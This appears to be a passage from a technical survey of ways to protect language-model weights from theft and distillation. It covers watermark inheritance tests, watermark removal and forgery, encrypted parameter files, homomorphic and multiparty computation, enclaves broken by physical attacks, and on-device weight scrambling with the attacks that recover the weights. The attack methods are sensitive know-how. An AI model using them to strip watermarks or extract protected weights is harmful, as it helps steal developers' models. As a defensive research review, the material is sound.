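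Counting works badly when the student rarely repeats the contexts in which the teacher's preference showed. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, look for the mark in the student's parameters instead. They trained two students from the same base model, one on marked answers and one on unmarked answers from the same teacher. Both students' parameters moved in a shared direction as they learned the task. The parameters of the student trained on marked answers also moved slightly in a second direction, which depended on the key.

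An investigator who has only the suspect's text can't measure that movement, so Chang and colleagues estimate it with a small clean model called the probe. For each of the suspect's answers, they calculate how the probe's parameters would have to change to make the answer more likely, then average these changes into one direction. They do the same for the teacher's answers under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that the provider never used. The directions look alike at first because they all reflect the same kind of text, so the researchers remove the 100 components that best explain how 43 unrelated models differ, then compare what is left.

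If the suspect learned from marked answers, its direction should lie closer to the real key's than to the decoys'. The p-value comes from the real key's rank:

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / 1,000

Four such decoys give 0.005, and none gives 0.001, the lowest value the test can produce with 999 decoys.

In the main experiment, the researchers used *TextSeal* to watermark the answers of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher. They fine-tuned 24 published models, with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters, on 1,900 of the teacher's mathematics solutions. They repeated this up to 50 times per model for each window length and collected about a million tokens from every student. The table gives the share of students that each test detected with its false-positive rate set to 1 in 1,000.

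| Window | Direction test | Token-counting test of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 79% | 29% |
| 2 tokens | 66% | 12% |
| 3 tokens | 45% | 1.3% |

The direction test also worked on students of three other teachers and with three other watermarks. With SynthID, the method behind Claude's mark, it detected all the students when the watermark used a one-token window and 96% when it used a three-token window, at a false positive rate of 1%.

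Chang and colleagues say that most of the students the test misses failed to learn the task, so escaping detection would mean giving up the stolen ability. The results support this only in part. With a three-token window and the strictest threshold, the test detected 92% of students built on the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B but only 24% of those built on the base version, although both groups solved nearly 90% of the problems in a school mathematics test.

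The owner also has to test a suspect on the subject it copied. With a three-token window and a false accusation rate of 1 in 100, the test detected 83% of a group of students when the questions came from the collection they had learned from. It detected 38% and 10% on two other sets of mathematics problems, 4% on coding and 1% on general conversation. A negative result in one subject therefore doesn't rule out copying in another. Preparing the test also takes a lot of work, since the teacher has to answer 512 prompts under each of 1,000 keys, but the resulting 512,000 answers can be reused for any number of suspects.

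### Marks in reasoning, and attempts to remove them

The students above learned from reasoning traces, which are long and so offer many places for a mark. In July 2026, Peizhuo Lv and colleagues presented *ReasMark*, a watermark meant to trace a model's reasoning to its source even after distillation. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes software that rewrites the teacher's reasoning before the customer receives it, while keeping the answer correct. The rewritten reasoning can carry a watermark, which the researchers detected in students with essentially no false alarms.

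A copier who expects a mark may try to remove it. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three removal methods on several watermarks and pairs of models. Two of the methods, one applied before the student's training and one afterwards, completely removed the inherited marks. The one applied afterwards also preserved what the student had learned and needed little computation. In the paper's opening example, the test for the mark gives a p-value of 9 × 10⁻²³ for a student trained directly on the marked text and 0.3 after removal, a value that a model not trained on that text would often produce.

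Those results are from 2025, before the direction test, which has a similar weakness. The direction test withstood further training of the student by reinforcement learning, as well as mild compression, which lowered detection by at most three percentage points. Further fine-tuning on unmarked examples did much more damage. With a one-token window and a false accusation rate of 1 in 100, detection fell to 16% after the students trained on multilingual mathematics and to 1% after they trained on general reasoning. Their mathematics scores improved at the same time. A developer might well do this kind of training for ordinary reasons, without knowing about the mark.

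The mark was still in the parameters, where a test detected it in 97% and 82% of the same students. However, the test also used the copier's training answers, which an owner would not normally have. Chang and colleagues found the same split when they rewrote the teacher's answers before training.

In a wider comparison, Liu and colleagues found that signals from GINSEW, the 2024 method and antidistillation fingerprinting often did not appear in student models.

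### What a positive result proves

A low p-value shows that the suspect model's output depends on the secret key. Since the key is secret and random, the most likely explanation is that the model was trained on text generated with it. The test does not show who collected that text or whether they broke any rules to get it.

People publish what chatbots write for them, and many developers train on text from the web. If the ChatGPT conversations that users shared in 2023 had carried a watermark, a model trained on them would have tested positive for it even if its developer had never queried OpenAI. The same could happen to a company that fine-tunes a published base model without knowing that the base model's maker distilled it from someone else's model. Such cases will probably become more common as more providers watermark everything their models write.

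The direction test helps to separate distillation from casual exposure because its detection rate depends on how much of the training text is marked. In the experiment with 1,900 mathematics solutions, it did no better than chance when 10% or fewer were marked, and it detected more than 90% of students once 75% were. The test is therefore unlikely to flag a developer whose web data includes a little marked text, but it may also miss a copier who mixes one teacher's answers into a much larger collection. A more sensitive test, such as the 2024 method applied to the parameters, would catch more of these copiers but would also be more likely to flag developers who used marked text by accident.

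A student model that has learned its teacher's watermark also produces watermarked text, which a detector may wrongly attribute to the teacher. In 2025 researchers used distillation to train models that forge another model's watermark while keeping their general abilities. If a third company trained a model on forged text, that model could test positive for the teacher's watermark without having been trained on the teacher's answers.

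The owner could also cheat. An owner who tried 1,000 keys against an innocent model would expect about one to reach a p-value of 0.001 by chance. The p-value is valid only if the owner fixed the key beforehand, so text watermarks need the same kind of time-stamped registration as the triggers discussed earlier. Chang and colleagues' test is also hard for an outsider to check, because the answers under the decoy keys have to come from the owner's model.

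The tests also require different access to the suspect model:

| Test | What the examiner needs from the suspect | What else the examiner needs |
|---|---|---|
| GINSEW | Token probabilities | The secret groups, function and frequency |
| 2024 radioactivity test | Parameters for the strongest version; otherwise generated text | The key and, for the text version, fresh marked answers from the teacher |
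| Antidistillation fingerprinting | Token probabilities, or one sampled token for each context | The key and a set of contexts related to the training data |
| Direction test | About a million tokens of text | The key, the teacher, a probe and a collection of unrelated models |

Published models are the easiest to examine, since anyone can download them and calculate the probabilities directly. If a suspect model is available only as a service, its provider can withhold the probabilities or close the examiner's account. Outsiders cannot examine a model that its developer uses only internally.

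These tests give a result only after the copier has the abilities it wanted. If the copier has published the parameters, everyone who downloaded them has those abilities too.

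## Encrypting parameters in storage and during computation, 2023–2026

Encryption is meant to stop a thief from getting a usable parameter file, not to trace a stolen copy. A provider can encrypt this file as easily as any other, but processors calculate with unencrypted numbers. Parameters encrypted on disk are therefore normally readable in memory while the model runs.

Some systems encrypt the parameters only in storage. Cryptographers have developed ways to compute with numbers that stay encrypted, but these are very slow. Chip makers offer a compromise, in which the processor decrypts the parameters inside an area that the machine's owner and operating system aren't meant to read.

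### Encrypted files

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds encryption to Safetensors, a popular file format for publishing language models. A Safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, shape and position of every tensor, or table of parameters, followed by the parameters themselves. CryptoTensors leaves the header readable, so that existing software can still locate the tensors, and encrypts each tensor with its own random key. It then encrypts those keys with a master key and stores them in the header, along with the owner's conditions for using the model and a digital signature that exposes any tampering.

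To load the model, a customer's software verifies the signature, checks the conditions it can check locally, and requests the master key from a key server. The server does its own checks, such as confirming the device's identity, before it sends the key. The owner can therefore put the encrypted file on a public website and control access through the key alone.

The encryption makes a model slower to load. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, an encrypted Qwen model with 32 billion parameters took 112 seconds to load instead of 7.6. It then produced 42.9 tokens a second, compared with 43.1 for the unencrypted version. Decryption accounted for only a small part of the delay. When Zhu and colleagues timed the loading of one large tensor, decryption took 0.06 of the 0.41 seconds, and copying data in memory took most of the rest.

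Once the model has loaded, its parameters are unencrypted in memory, and anyone who controls the machine can copy them, including a customer the owner authorised. Zhu and colleagues designed the format to protect against an attacker who has the file but not the keys, and they assume that the key server is trustworthy. The readable header also reveals the shape of every tensor, and therefore much of the architecture a thief would need.

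Encrypting only some of the tensors takes less time than encrypting all of them. Encrypting a tenth of them added about 5% to the time needed to save an 8-billion-parameter model. Zhu and colleagues suggest protecting only the proprietary or fine-tuned parts, which is sensible if everything else is in a published base model. But their tests of partial encryption measured only time and memory, so they don't show how much of the model a thief could rebuild.

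### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with a customer's data without decrypting it. Suppose a customer has a secret key, 7, and wants to hide the input 20. The customer picks a random number, 11, and sends it to the server together with

11 × 7 + 20 + 0.1 = 97.1

where 0.1 is a little random noise. The server multiplies both numbers by a weight of 3 and returns 33 and 291.3. The customer then works out 291.3 − 33 × 7 = 60.3, which is close to the right answer, 60.

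Real schemes do this with very large polynomials. The noise in the example has tripled, and controlling noise is a large part of the work. In CKKS, the scheme behind most of the systems below, the server can multiply encrypted data only a limited number of times before it has to refresh the data with a slow operation called bootstrapping. CKKS can only add and multiply, so the server also has to approximate functions such as softmax.

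The input stays hidden from the server in this example, but the server uses the weight in plain form. Themis, a system that Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built to run Llama 3 8B, likewise encrypts the customer's prompt so that the provider can't read it. They state that they do not protect the model's weights, so a thief who breaks into the provider's server can still read them.

A provider could instead encrypt the parameters and let someone else's server run the model. But the answers would be encrypted under the provider's key, so the provider would have to decrypt each one. If the prompt were also encrypted, the server would have to multiply encrypted numbers by each other, which is slower than multiplying them by unencrypted weights.

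Secure multiparty computation can protect the parameters better. As *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) explains, it divides both the inputs and the weights into secret shares and gives them to several parties, who must not collude. Take an input x = 4 and a weight w = 3. Two parties might hold 9 and −5 as their shares of x, and −6 and 9 as their shares of w. They also hold shares of two random numbers prepared beforehand, a = 6 and b = 5, and of the product ab = 30. They tell each other only enough to work out x − a and w − b, which are both −2. The product they want is

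xw = (x − a)(w − b) + (x − a)b + (w − b)a + ab = 4 − 10 − 12 + 30 = 12

Each party can calculate its own share of the right-hand side, and the shares add up to 12. Neither party has seen x or w. Real systems use remainders after division by a large number, so that a single share reveals nothing. Multiplying two secret numbers requires the parties to exchange messages, and functions such as softmax require many more.

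Who this protects depends on who the parties are. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *From Models to Services*, a survey of security for hosted models, that if the parties are the customer and the provider, the customer doesn't see the weights and the provider doesn't see the prompt. But the provider still has a complete model that someone could steal. If two independent companies each hold one set of shares, and nobody keeps the original where a thief can reach it, the thief has to break into both companies.

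Both techniques are still far too slow for a chatbot. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent time for homomorphic encryption. It automatically divides the work among several GPUs, the processors that run most language models. Its time, like that of Fan and colleagues, is a measurement of how long a server takes to read an encrypted prompt. *Cachemir* (2026) gives a time for each generated token, estimated from measurements of the model's separate parts. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) keeps the whole process on the server, including the choice of each token, so the customer can go offline until the answer is finished. PUMA, the multiparty system in the last row, dates from 2023.

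| System | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Read 128 tokens, Llama 3 8B | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 85.3 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Read 128 tokens, Llama 3 8B | Eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 21.6 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | Read 128 tokens, Llama 3 8B | One H100 GPU | 366.4 seconds |
| *Cachemir* | Write one token, Llama 3 8B | One A100 GPU | 97 seconds |
| Kanpak and Unat | Write one token, GPT-2 Small | One H100 GPU | 544 seconds |
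| PUMA, as cited by Zhou and colleagues | Write one token, 7-billion-parameter model | Several parties | About 5 minutes |

Without encryption, one RTX PRO 6000 would need at least about ten milliseconds to process the prompt, the time it takes to read Llama 3 8B's 16 gigabytes of parameters from its memory. The encrypted calculation by You and colleagues therefore takes up to about 8,500 times as long on the same card. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) estimates in passing that the factor is 10,000 to 100,000 for full language models.

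### Enclaves and attestation

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. A server processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so an administrator who inspects that memory sees only scrambled data. Recent Nvidia models extend this protection to the GPU, where most of a language model's computation runs.

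The owner also needs evidence that the enclave is genuine before sending it anything valuable, and remote attestation provides it. The chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the software loaded into the enclave and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Anyone can then check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they expected.

A typical system would take a request from encrypted file to answer like this:

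1. The provider encrypts the parameters and copies the file to a server. The key stays with a separate key service.
2. The server starts an enclave, which loads the inference software and creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private.
3. The processor signs a report containing the software's fingerprint and the enclave's public key. The GPU produces a signed report of its own.
4. The key service checks both reports against a list of approved hardware and software. It then encrypts the parameter key with the enclave's public key and sends it.
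5. The enclave decrypts the parameters and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.
6. A customer sends an encrypted prompt. The enclave decrypts it, the GPU runs the model, and the enclave encrypts the answer for the customer.

The first five steps happen when the server starts, and only the last happens for each request. CryptoTensors could supply the encrypted file because its conditions can require an attestation report.

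Confidential computing on a GPU is much faster than calculating with encrypted numbers, because the GPU works on unencrypted ones. In 2024, the company Phala Network tested language models on Nvidia's H100 and found that the protection slowed most typical queries by less than 7%. The delay came mainly from moving data between the CPU and the GPU, so it almost disappeared for large models and long texts.

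Providers have published designs of this kind, though not always to protect parameters. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, uses attestation mainly to assure users that Apple can't read their requests. In May 2024, OpenAI called for GPUs that would let weights stay encrypted until they reached authorised hardware. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs described a system intended to protect both customers' data and model weights.

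RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that enclaves were the next strategic step for protecting weights, although the GPU versions were not yet ready for production. RAND set three conditions: the enclave must resist physical attacks, the key must be generated inside it and stored nowhere else, and it must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but the model's response. The typical system above does not meet the second condition, because a thief could take the key from the key service.

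### Attacks with a screwdriver

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The processor always encrypts the same content at the same address in the same way, which creates patterns that let them recover the keys Intel's chips use for attestation. With such a key, they could forge attestation reports for a machine with no protection. They showed that this also undermined Nvidia's protection for GPUs. A few weeks earlier, other researchers had published Battering RAM, an attack that used a $50 device to reach protected memory on Intel and AMD servers with an older type of memory.

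These attacks cast doubt on whether attestation proves that distant hardware is trustworthy. A thief could buy one server, extract its attestation key at home, and use forged reports to obtain parameters from any key service that accepts all genuine chips of that type. A provider can reduce this risk by releasing keys only to particular chips in data centres that it guards itself. Because the attacks need physical access to a server, they don't show that a remote hacker can read an enclave.

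Intel and AMD replied that they did not design the products to resist such attacks. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from an industry task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) write that commercial AI chips in general are not designed to resist them either. They add that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs depend on an enclave in the CPU to isolate memory and verify code. They call for GPUs that can protect themselves even when the rest of the server is compromised, and for tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted.

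### Which attackers encryption stops

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5, and describes a matching security level for each. It recommends encrypting weights from the lowest level, managing the keys in a dedicated system from the second, and using enclaves from the fourth. The last column below is an assessment of what encryption contributes, but RAND requires many other measures at every level.

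| Class | Typical attackers | What encryption contributes |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | Makes a stray copy of the file useless |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | The same, if the keys are stored separately |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | File encryption fails against an employee who can use the key; an enclave can keep the parameters from administrators |
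| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | An enclave adds one layer, if it resists physical attack; RAND asks for four independent layers |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | Not enough; RAND considered its matching security level unachievable in 2024 |

Insiders are hard to exclude because somebody has to train the model, approve the software and manage the keys. At its third security level, RAND would allow no more than 20 people to copy the weights and require several of them to approve each copy.

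Attestation proves which program is running inside the enclave, but an approved program can still have a flaw that lets an attacker take control of it. Even harmless-looking functions can leak a model. RAND gives the example of code that reads a single weight, which an attacker could run repeatedly to collect every weight. Thiergart and colleagues say current chips cannot stop attackers from combining permitted operations in this way.

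Both documents therefore recommend a physical limit on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. RAND suggests a yearly limit of perhaps 5% of the model's size, so copying the whole model would take 20 years. But a thief might need only part of the model, or a version with less precise numbers, and RAND advises assuming that the useful information is at least ten times smaller than the file. Copying that much might take only two years.

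Encryption is also less suited to protecting the research ideas behind a model than its parameters. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels to these ideas, which an employee may be able to pass on in a brief conversation.

All this assumes that the provider controls the server. On a customer's phone or laptop, an enclave seldom has the memory or speed to run a whole language model (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*), so designers often scramble the weights and leave them outside the enclave.

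### Why hidden parameters can still be distilled

Distillation bypasses encrypted files, encrypted computation and secure enclaves, because customers need readable answers and an attacker can train a student model on those answers.

A limit on outgoing data doesn't help much either, because answers take up little space. The 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train its smaller models would come to about 3 gigabytes of text if they averaged 1,000 tokens each. That would be about 0.5% of the size of R1, the teacher model, which takes up about 670 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. It would also be well within RAND's suggested annual limit.

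Encryption can make distillation harder to notice. Starting at its third security level, RAND recommends watching for and blocking queries that look like distillation. A provider can do this inside an enclave if the approved software includes these checks. With homomorphic encryption, the provider can count a customer's queries but can't read them.

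## Scrambling parameters on users' devices, 2024–2026

When a model runs on a phone or laptop, a user who might steal it already has the machine, and encrypting the file protects the model only until it starts. A provider can avoid the problem by shipping a smaller model whose theft would matter little, but some products, such as software for cars and robots, need a capable model and can't rely on a network connection.

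Many devices have an enclave, but it is small and slow. Saini and colleagues put the protected memory at 16 to 64 megabytes for Arm's TrustZone and about 128 megabytes for Intel's enclaves on personal computers. A single matrix in one layer of Llama 3 8B takes up 112 megabytes. In their tests, multiplying by that matrix inside an Intel enclave took more than 70 milliseconds, which comes to over two seconds per token across the model's 32 layers. Enclaves that extend to the GPU would remove much of this difficulty, but so far they are found mainly on Nvidia's data-centre chips.

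The device's owner can also try to attack the enclave physically, as researchers have done with server chips. The schemes below still rely on the enclave keeping its data secret.

### Sharing the work with an open processor

The usual solution is to scramble the weights and leave them in ordinary memory, where the GPU can use them. The GPU does the heavy multiplication, while the enclave stores the scrambling secret and corrects the results. The idea grew out of Slalom, a 2019 system by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh that hid a user's inputs from the GPU but left the model's weights exposed to it.

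In a small example, one layer computes y = Wx, where W has three rows and two columns and the input x is (2, 1). Each output is one row of W multiplied by x, so the row (1, 2) gives 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4.

| | First row | Second row | Third row | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2) | (3, 0) | (−1, 4) | (4, 6, 2) |
| Shuffled | (−1, 4) | (1, 2) | (3, 0) | (2, 4, 6) |

The GPU receives only the shuffled rows and returns (2, 4, 6). The enclave uses the secret order to restore the output to (4, 6, 2). A thief who copies the shuffled matrix and runs it without the enclave passes the numbers to the next layer in the wrong order, and after a few layers the output is nonsense. Three rows have only six possible orders, but for 4,096 rows the number of possible orders has about 13,000 digits.

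The enclave can also multiply each row by a secret number and later divide the matching output by it, or add a secret mask R to the weights W. With a mask, the GPU returns Wx + Rx, and the enclave subtracts Rx. A completely random R would hide the weights well, but calculating Rx would take the enclave as long as calculating Wx, so there would be no point in using the GPU. Designers therefore choose masks that are mostly zeros or that repeat a simple pattern. Most of the weaknesses found since 2025 come from this need for secrets that take little computation to remove.

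### TransLinkGuard and its relatives

*TransLinkGuard* (2024) shuffles the weights in every layer of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. As Saini and colleagues explain, each layer uses two secret orders. Most of its matrices take input in the first order, which the previous layer's output already follows. The shuffles in the weights and the input cancel out, so the GPU can do these calculations alone. The layer's last matrix takes input in the second order, which is stored only in the enclave, so the GPU has to send the numbers there once per layer to be reordered.

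The enclave adds a random mask to the numbers before it shuffles them, because otherwise the device's owner could compare the numbers before and after the shuffle and work out the order. The GPU multiplies the masked, shuffled numbers by the last matrix, and the enclave subtracts the mask's effect.

TransLinkGuard reports that the enclave's work for a single layer was less than 0.01% of the model's arithmetic, and that the method had a thirtieth of the overhead of comparable defences. It also reports that a thief with the scrambled weights did no better than one who could only query the model.

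The scrambled weights are useless to a thief who runs them as they are. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied TransLinkGuard's shuffles to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Used directly, the shuffled weights scored 53.3% on a sentiment test with two possible answers, about what guessing would give, compared with 96.7% for the unscrambled weights. On a test with three possible answers, the shuffled weights scored 31.1% and the unscrambled weights 91.4%.

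CoreGuard, which several of the same researchers published in 2025, is designed for general-purpose language models. According to the review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), its designers worried about "foundational capability stealing", in which a thief adapts a stolen model to other tasks. A defence that makes the model fail at its original task may not prevent this, because the thief can fine-tune whatever general ability remains.

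SLIP splits up the parameters and masks the inputs to the part it gives the GPU. TSQP, which is for quantised models, trains a set of weights to look unlike the originals and hides the scaling factors needed to use them.

*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Samsung that removes part of the model instead of rearranging it. The method moves the few strongest patterns in each weight matrix, four by default, into the adapters that customise the model for particular tasks. Part of each adapter stays in the enclave as a key. With the key, the customised model works exactly as before. Without these patterns, GPT-2 continued a sentence about a video game by repeating "a" endlessly. The method added 0.22% to the running time of part of an image generator on a phone.

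Ahn and colleagues claim that their method resists known attacks in practice, not that it is cryptographically secure, and their own tests show that a thief can repair much of the damage to a stolen model. Without the patterns, the image generator's score for how well its pictures matched their captions fell from 0.267 to 0.118. Fine-tuning the damaged model on 100,000 examples raised the score to 0.231, recovering about three-quarters of the loss.

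### What shuffling leaves visible

A thief doesn't have to try every possible order of a shuffled matrix if the rows themselves are recognisable. In 2025 Pengli Wang and colleagues showed in *Game of Arrows* that they often are when a company fine-tunes a published base model. Fine-tuning usually changes each row only slightly, so a row (1, 2) in the company's model might have been (1.1, 1.9) in the base. If each row is drawn as an arrow, these two point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.998. Shuffling moves the company's row to another place in the matrix and scaling changes its length, but neither changes its direction, so anyone with the public model can recognise it.

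Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, list TransLinkGuard, TSQP and CoreGuard among the schemes with this weakness.

Wang and colleagues proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which turns the arrows as well. Each row wᵢ becomes

wᵢ′ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

before the shuffle. The numbers pᵢ and qᵢ are different for each row, while the mask v is the same for all of them. If v is (2, −1), p is 2 and q is 3, the row (1, 2) becomes (8, 1), which points somewhere else entirely. The GPU multiplies this by the input (2, 1) and gets 17. The enclave works out v · x = 3, subtracts 3 × 3 and divides by 2, which gives the correct output, 4. It needs to calculate v · x only once for the whole matrix, so the correction is cheap.

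Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering weights protected by ArrowCloak was as hard as "learning with errors", the problem of finding secret numbers from many equations that each contain a small random error. Much modern cryptography relies on the difficulty of this problem. Proving the claim would require showing that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues found that Wang and colleagues had only rewritten their scheme in the notation of learning with errors, which doesn't show that the scheme is hard to break, because an easy problem can be written that way too. The rounding and the random distributions also didn't match the standard problem. Another group had questioned the argument in July 2026.

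The proof was faulty, and the scheme itself was also weak. Every row's mask is a multiple of the same v. A thief can't work out v from a single row, but can estimate it from the whole matrix, where it is by far the strongest pattern. Once the thief removes its effect, the arrows are recognisable again. Using only the public base and the scrambled weights, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the secret order across six pairs of models and tasks, including BERT, GPT-2 and two image generators. The three classifiers they rebuilt gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs. For BERT, the whole calculation took under 12 seconds.

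An obvious fix is to use more than one mask direction. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues tried this on BERT, whose rows mostly contain 768 numbers. The last column compares the arithmetic the enclave does for its corrections with the arithmetic it would need to do all the protected multiplications itself.

| Mask directions | Secret order recovered | Same answer as the original | Enclave's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
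| 1 (ArrowCloak) | 100% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.1% | 100% |

The test has two possible answers, so the copy in the last row does no better than random guessing. By that row, however, the enclave is doing as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU.

All these results depend on the thief having the right public model. When Liu, Ouyang and colleagues used an independently trained GPT-2 instead, they recovered only 0.09% of the order. A company that builds its model on its own unpublished base is much less exposed to this matching. If the base is public, a thief can identify it by how well its rows match.

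### Masks that the enclave uses again

In February 2026 Saini and colleagues found a different weakness, in the random masks that systems like TransLinkGuard add to the numbers passing through a layer. Attackers can exploit it without a public base model. To subtract a mask's effect, the enclave needs the product of the mask and the last matrix, and computing that for a new mask takes the full multiplication. When their implementation of a protected Llama 3 8B generated new masks each time, the first token of an answer to a 128-token prompt took 187 seconds.

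The practical alternative is to prepare a small set of masks in advance, perhaps ten, and store the effect of each. For every query, the enclave mixes the masks in new random proportions and their effects in the same proportions. This reduces the wait to 3.6 seconds and the memory needed for each layer from about 224 megabytes to 0.7 megabytes.

The mixtures are less random than they look because they all combine the same few stored masks. If the enclave had only two masks, (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 3), every mixture would have the form (a, b, 2a + 3b), so the first two numbers would determine the third. With ten masks for a layer with thousands of numbers, a thief can find a similar regularity after little more than ten observations, and use it to separate the mask from what it was hiding, including the secret order. Saini and colleagues recovered one layer's secrets from Llama 3 8B in about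 six minutes, and showed that the method scales to models with 405 billion parameters.

Storing more masks only delays the attack slightly. A 128-megabyte enclave has room for at most 56 masks per layer in Llama 3 8B, and fewer in practice. The same shortcut also undermined Soter and TSQP, which use mixtures of stored test inputs to check for tampering with the GPU's work. Saini and colleagues simulated the protocols for most of these tests and did not attack commercial products, but the regularity they exploited comes from the design rather than a programming mistake.

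### A limit on cheap scrambling

Each of these breaks exploited a particular scheme, so a designer could hope to survive by combining several tricks. In September 2026 Zhou, Li and colleagues examined that hope. They showed that the weight scrambling in seven published schemes consists of just four operations: adding a mask that is mostly zeros (S), adding a mask built from a few directions (L), scaling (D) and shuffling (P). However a designer combines them, the result can be written, for y = Wx, as

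P · D · (W + S + L)

Two shuffles in a row, for instance, are equivalent to a single shuffle, so a scheme that uses all four operations is the strongest this set allows.

The scrambling isn't strong enough. Scaling and shuffling keep the direction of each row, a mask that is mostly zeros leaves most of the numbers unchanged, and a mask built from a few directions leaves all the other directions unchanged. Zhou, Li and colleagues tested five of the schemes, and all four operations together, on ten pairs of models and tasks. Their simulated thief knew the public base model, saw several differently scrambled versions of the weights and had at most 1% of the original training data. The table gives average accuracy.

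| Scheme | What it does to the weights | Thief using the scrambled weights directly | Thief exploiting the leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Alters a small fraction of the numbers | 39.6% | 90.5% |
| LoRO | Adds a mask built from a few directions | 41.1% | 90.6% |
| TSQP | Scales | 40.5% | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | Shuffles | 41.0% | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | Scales, masks and shuffles | 41.0% | 90.3% |
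| All four operations | | 39.7% | 90.0% |

The unscrambled weights scored 91.1%. A thief who ignored the scrambled weights and fine-tuned the public base model on the same small amount of data scored 62.5%, so the scrambled weights were nearly as useful to a thief as the unscrambled ones.

Changing the secrets often, a standard precaution in cryptography, can make scrambled weights less secure. Each new version hides some information about the weights but reveals other information, and a thief who keeps every version can compare them.

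Zhou, Li and colleagues conclude that a scheme has to blend rows with one another, so that no exposed row is a disguised copy of a single original. In the earlier example, the enclave could replace (1, 2) and (3, 0) with their sum, (4, 2), and with the first plus twice the second, (7, 2). Neither new row is a multiple of an original row. The GPU returns 10 and 16, and the enclave recovers the original results by computing 2 × 10 − 16 = 4 and 16 − 10 = 6. The columns must also be blended, which requires blending the inputs. Each blend combines only two rows or columns, which keeps the enclave's work small.

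With both kinds of blending, the thief's average accuracy fell to 62.2%, about the same as without access to the scrambled weights. On one sentiment test the thief still beat that baseline, 66.9% to 51.2%. Zhou, Li and colleagues don't claim general security. They ran their existing attack against the new scheme without adapting it, and ArrowCloak had also looked safe against the attack its designers had in mind.

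Their timings also suggest that the tiny overheads reported for such schemes can understate the real delay. In their prototype, one block of BERT took 903 milliseconds with the new scheme and 923 with ArrowCloak. The GPU's multiplications took only about five or six milliseconds, and nearly all the rest was spent scrambling, moving data and correcting results. A faster implementation would no doubt help, but a count of the enclave's arithmetic, like the one reported for TransLinkGuard, does not include the time spent moving data.

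### Amulet's stronger claim

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had already proposed blending every row with every other in *Amulet*. This was practical because each layer's weights undo the previous layer's scrambling and apply their own, so the enclave doesn't have to correct each layer.

Suppose one layer multiplies by 3 and the next by 5, so an input of 2 becomes 30. The enclave picks the secret numbers 2, 4 and 10, and stores the first weight as 3 × 4/2 = 6 and the second as 5 × 10/4 = 12.5. It then multiplies the input by the first secret number, 2, to get 4. The GPU calculates 4 × 6 × 12.5 = 300, and the enclave divides by 10 to get 30. Amulet does this with large random matrices instead of single numbers, and needs the enclave only at the start and end of each query.

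The functions between the matrices are harder to protect, because applying such a function to a blend of numbers doesn't give the same blend of the results. For those steps, Amulet temporarily turns the blend into a shuffle, which doesn't interfere with the function, and hides the shuffled values in a larger table.

On a laptop, protected models took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as unprotected ones, and the GPT-2 family took about 2.9 times as long. Amulet was eight to nine times faster than running everything in the enclave. The extra tables make models larger, and the largest image classifier tested grew from 223 to 677 megabytes. The enclave also has to prepare new random masks for each query, which took about 0.7 seconds for the smallest GPT-2, but it can do this while the device is idle.

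Mao and colleagues claim that the mutual information between the weights and everything a thief can observe is zero, however many queries the thief makes. If that is right, no amount of computing power would help the thief recover the weights, and comparing directions with a public model would reveal nothing about them. This claim is far stronger than any made for the other schemes.

The proof, however, assumes that the scrambling matrices are independent and uniformly random among all invertible matrices. No such uniform distribution exists for ordinary real numbers, and the design draws the entries from between −1 and 1. Invertible blending also can't change a matrix's rank, the number of rows that aren't combinations of others, so the rank stays visible. And in a transformer, each attention block adds its output to its input, so Amulet must use the same scrambling matrix for both. These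 limits don't amount to an attack, but they mean that "zero" describes an idealised version of the scheme.

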